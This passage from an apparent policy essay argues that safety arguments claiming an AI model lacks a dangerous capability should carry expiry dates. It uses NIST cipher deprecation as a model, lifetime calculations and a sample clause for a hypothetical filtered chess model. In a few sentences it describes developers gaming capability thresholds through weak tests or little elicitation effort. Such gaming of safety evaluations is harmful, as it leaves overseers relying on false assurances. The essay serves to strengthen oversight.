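The contrast is less sharp for public-key ciphers. NIST's estimate of RSA's strength assumes that attackers use currently known methods, and NIST warns that new attacks could leave some algorithms completely insecure. Even a careful measurement of the work an attack requires therefore covers only the attacks people have thought of, and a failed rediscovery test has the same limitation. Still, cryptographers have been attacking RSA in public since the 1970s, while a new filtered model may have had only a few weeks of private testing.

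Users of an expired cipher can also switch to a replacement, since NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024. An AI developer whose argument expires may have no other argument ready. AI developers also mostly set the thresholds for their own products, whereas NIST doesn't sell the ciphers it retires.

Despite these advantages, a deadline doesn't make people act. An October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited by EconoTimes, found that none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it reviewed. The White House order at least makes clear who is responsible by giving each agency 30 days to name an official to lead the switch.

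### Why triggers may not be enough

Many small changes can add up to a large one without setting off any trigger. Suppose a developer reviews its argument whenever a new paper or tool raises the model's chance of success at the harmful task by a fifth. Ten changes that each raise it by a tenth would go unreviewed, and together they would make success 2.6 times as likely:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

A developer could fix this case by comparing every change with the situation at release. But it would still have to notice all ten changes, and some may be papers in subjects that nobody was monitoring. An expiry date would require someone to retest the whole system even if all the monitoring had failed.

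Developers also benefit from delay. A review costs money and may lead to restrictions on a product the company sells, so even an honest company has a reason to interpret unclear evidence in its own favor when it decides for itself whether a trigger has been met. With an expiry condition, the company loses its argument if it waits too long, so it has a reason to start the tests early.

Painter reports a similar effect from if-then commitments. Managers tend to see model development as essential to the company and safety work as good publicity. Once they realise unfinished safety work could delay the next model, they hire more people to do it. A date in the budget might have an even stronger effect, since everyone knows it will arrive.

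### Objections to expiry

An expiry date, such as 31 October 2027, only has to come early enough that the argument has probably not failed by then. Setting one doesn't require predicting to the month when a model will fill a gap in its knowledge, which nobody can do.

A simple model shows how early that is. Suppose the argument has a constant chance of failing, whatever its age, as the secret software flaws in the RAND study roughly did. If it lasts m years on average, and the developer accepts a chance r that it has already failed unnoticed by the last day, then the longest acceptable term is:

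term = −ln(1 − r) × m

For a 10% chance that the argument fails within the term, the term is about a tenth of the argument's average lifetime. If triggers promptly reveal three quarters of failures, the term can be four times as long for the same chance of an unnoticed failure.

| Average lifetime of the argument | Longest term without triggers | Longest term with good triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19 days | 2.5 months |
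| 2 years | 2.5 months | 10 months |
| 10 years | 13 months | 4.2 years |

The lifetimes are guesses, so the objection is still partly right. But the calculation is useful because it shows when the argument isn't worth using. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability despite filtering, which suggests that some gaps may last only months. A developer can hardly repeat a full set of tests every 19 days, and should rely on something other than this argument for such gaps.

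Thresholds have a different problem: tests saturate. Once models reach the top score, the test no longer separates capable models from dangerous ones. Painter describes how METR built AI research tasks that took experts eight hours. Models already did about as well as the experts had done in their first two hours, and Painter expected that even these tasks might saturate soon. An inability argument needs a test that the model fails, so the argument should expire if nobody has a harder test ready, even though the developer may be right that the saturated one was too easy to mean much.

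A developer can also game a threshold by choosing a test that its model is bad at, or by making little effort to get the model to pass. An outside tester with secret questions would make this harder, and the latest date limits the damage if it happens anyway. Painter also warns that companies writing reports easily slip from arguing that a model can't do something to merely exploring what it can do. A renewal should require the company to argue that the model can't do it.

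A system doesn't have to be withdrawn when its safety argument expires. This addresses the most practical objection to expiry conditions, that useful systems will disappear for no good reason. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped claiming inability in biology in 2025 but kept selling their models, with stronger safeguards. A developer could also adopt NIST's "deprecated" status and allow one more month of use if a named person examines and accepts the risk.

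An expiry condition will not always help. Painter mentions AI companies with fewer than 30 employees, one of which might have to halt its research to meet stricter security requirements. Regular renewals could be a similar burden. If a small company runs a filtered model that hospitals depend on, a late test report could do more harm than the hazard it was meant to rule out. The company should therefore prepare and test its fallback before the argument expires. Mistakes will still happen, but they are easier to justify when the possible harm is catastrophic than when it is minor.

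A developer may also object that withdrawing its model is pointless if a rival's model can do the same thing. Early proposals for if-then commitments had an escape clause for this situation. A company that thought stopping would be worse than continuing could continue, but it had to tell the authorities and the public that the overall risk was now intolerably high. An expiry condition is compatible with such a clause, but the developer would have to make that argument openly instead of continuing to cite the missing knowledge.

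### Weights that nobody can recall

Most of these replies assume that the developer can do something when the argument expires. After an open-weight release, it can do very little.

Cryptographers face a similar problem with intercepted messages. An eavesdropper can save encrypted data and wait for a way to read it, and encrypting the original again with a better cipher does nothing to the saved copy. NIST therefore counts backwards. If an algorithm's security lifetime ends on 31 December 2030, nobody should use it after 31 December 2026 to encrypt data that must stay secret for four years. The same rule for an open-weight model would be:

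latest release date = date the argument fails − period of use

So the developer has to forecast the argument's whole lifetime before release, because renewing the argument later doesn't change the copies already released. The period of use is hard to estimate too. People were still using gpt-oss 16 months after its release. NIST warns that organisations have often treated decisions about sensitive data as temporary, then found that the data stayed sensitive much longer than expected.

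Suppose people use a model for three years, and the argument again has a constant chance of failing. If such arguments last m years on average, the chance that this one lasts all three years is e^(−3 ÷ m). That is 22% if the average is two years and 74% if it is ten. To reach 90%, the average would have to be about 28 years. Triggers don't improve these odds, since the developer can't repair the copies when a trigger goes off.

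The period that matters may be shorter than three years, because attackers will switch to better models as they come out. If it is one year, an average lifetime of nine and a half years is enough to give the argument a 90% chance of lasting that long. But the filtered model would then have stopped mattering only because somebody released a more dangerous one, so the public would be no safer.

Few gaps are likely to last that long, except perhaps those that depend on unpublished laboratory measurements. For the rest, a developer who cites missing knowledge to justify an open release would also need to show that the harm would be tolerable if the argument failed, or that other protections would be ready by then.

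### A sample clause

Suppose the chess developer finishes a filtered model called Rook-1 and launches it on 1 January 2027. It guesses that the argument will last two years on average and that its triggers will catch three quarters of failures, which gives a term of ten months. The clause might read:

1. This argument covers Rook-1, version 1.0, in the developer's own app, with no further training, a search tool that excludes chess sites, and at most ten minutes of reasoning per answer.
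2. The claim is that this system cannot coach a club player to win tournament games with the King's Gambit.
3. The argument ends when the system scores 10% or more on an outside tester's secret coaching test, with any public document in its input, or on 31 October 2027, whichever comes first.
4. The developer may renew the argument only with tests from the previous 60 days that include the latest public documents.
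5. The head of safety announces the end of the argument within one working day. The outside tester may also announce it.
6. From then on, a classifier blocks questions about chess openings. If it isn't working within seven days, the developer withdraws the model.

In the hosted case, suppose a publisher releases a King's Gambit manual in April. The app's search tool can't reach it, but users can paste chapters into the conversation. The book's release is a trigger, so the tester repeats the coaching test with the best chapters in the input. Rook-1 scores 14%, which ends the argument six months early. The developer switches on the classifier the next day, and users lose help with openings but keep everything else.

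If nobody notices the manual, the argument still expires in October, but by then the developer will have wrongly relied on it for about six months. The clause also covers only the developer's app. Customers who use Rook-1 through an API can connect a search tool that includes chess sites, so the developer needs a separate clause for them, with a test that allows such tools.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights on 1 January instead. Item 1 is unenforceable from the first day, because the developer no longer controls any of its conditions. When the manual appears in April, the tester can still announce that the argument has ended, and the developer can take down its download page. But the classifier in item 6 would run only on the developer's computers, and withdrawing the model wouldn't delete copies already downloaded.

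For an open release, the clause would have to apply before publication. It might allow the developer to publish the weights only if outside reviewers agree that the claim will probably hold until 1 January 2030, even after hostile fine-tuning and with the best tools and literature likely to exist by then. Rook-1 would fail this test, since anyone could write a chess manual in the next three years. The developer could keep the model hosted, or argue for release on other grounds, for example that helping people win a few more games with the King's Gambit would do no serious harm.

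An expiry date would still have some use after an open release. Barker and Roginsky say that once weak encryption may have exposed a secret, refusing to decrypt the old data doesn't help, so the owner should tell users and replace the secret. The chess developer could likewise warn clubs that Rook-1 may now be able to teach the opening, so that they can practise the defence. The developer also could not reuse the expired argument to justify releasing Rook-2.
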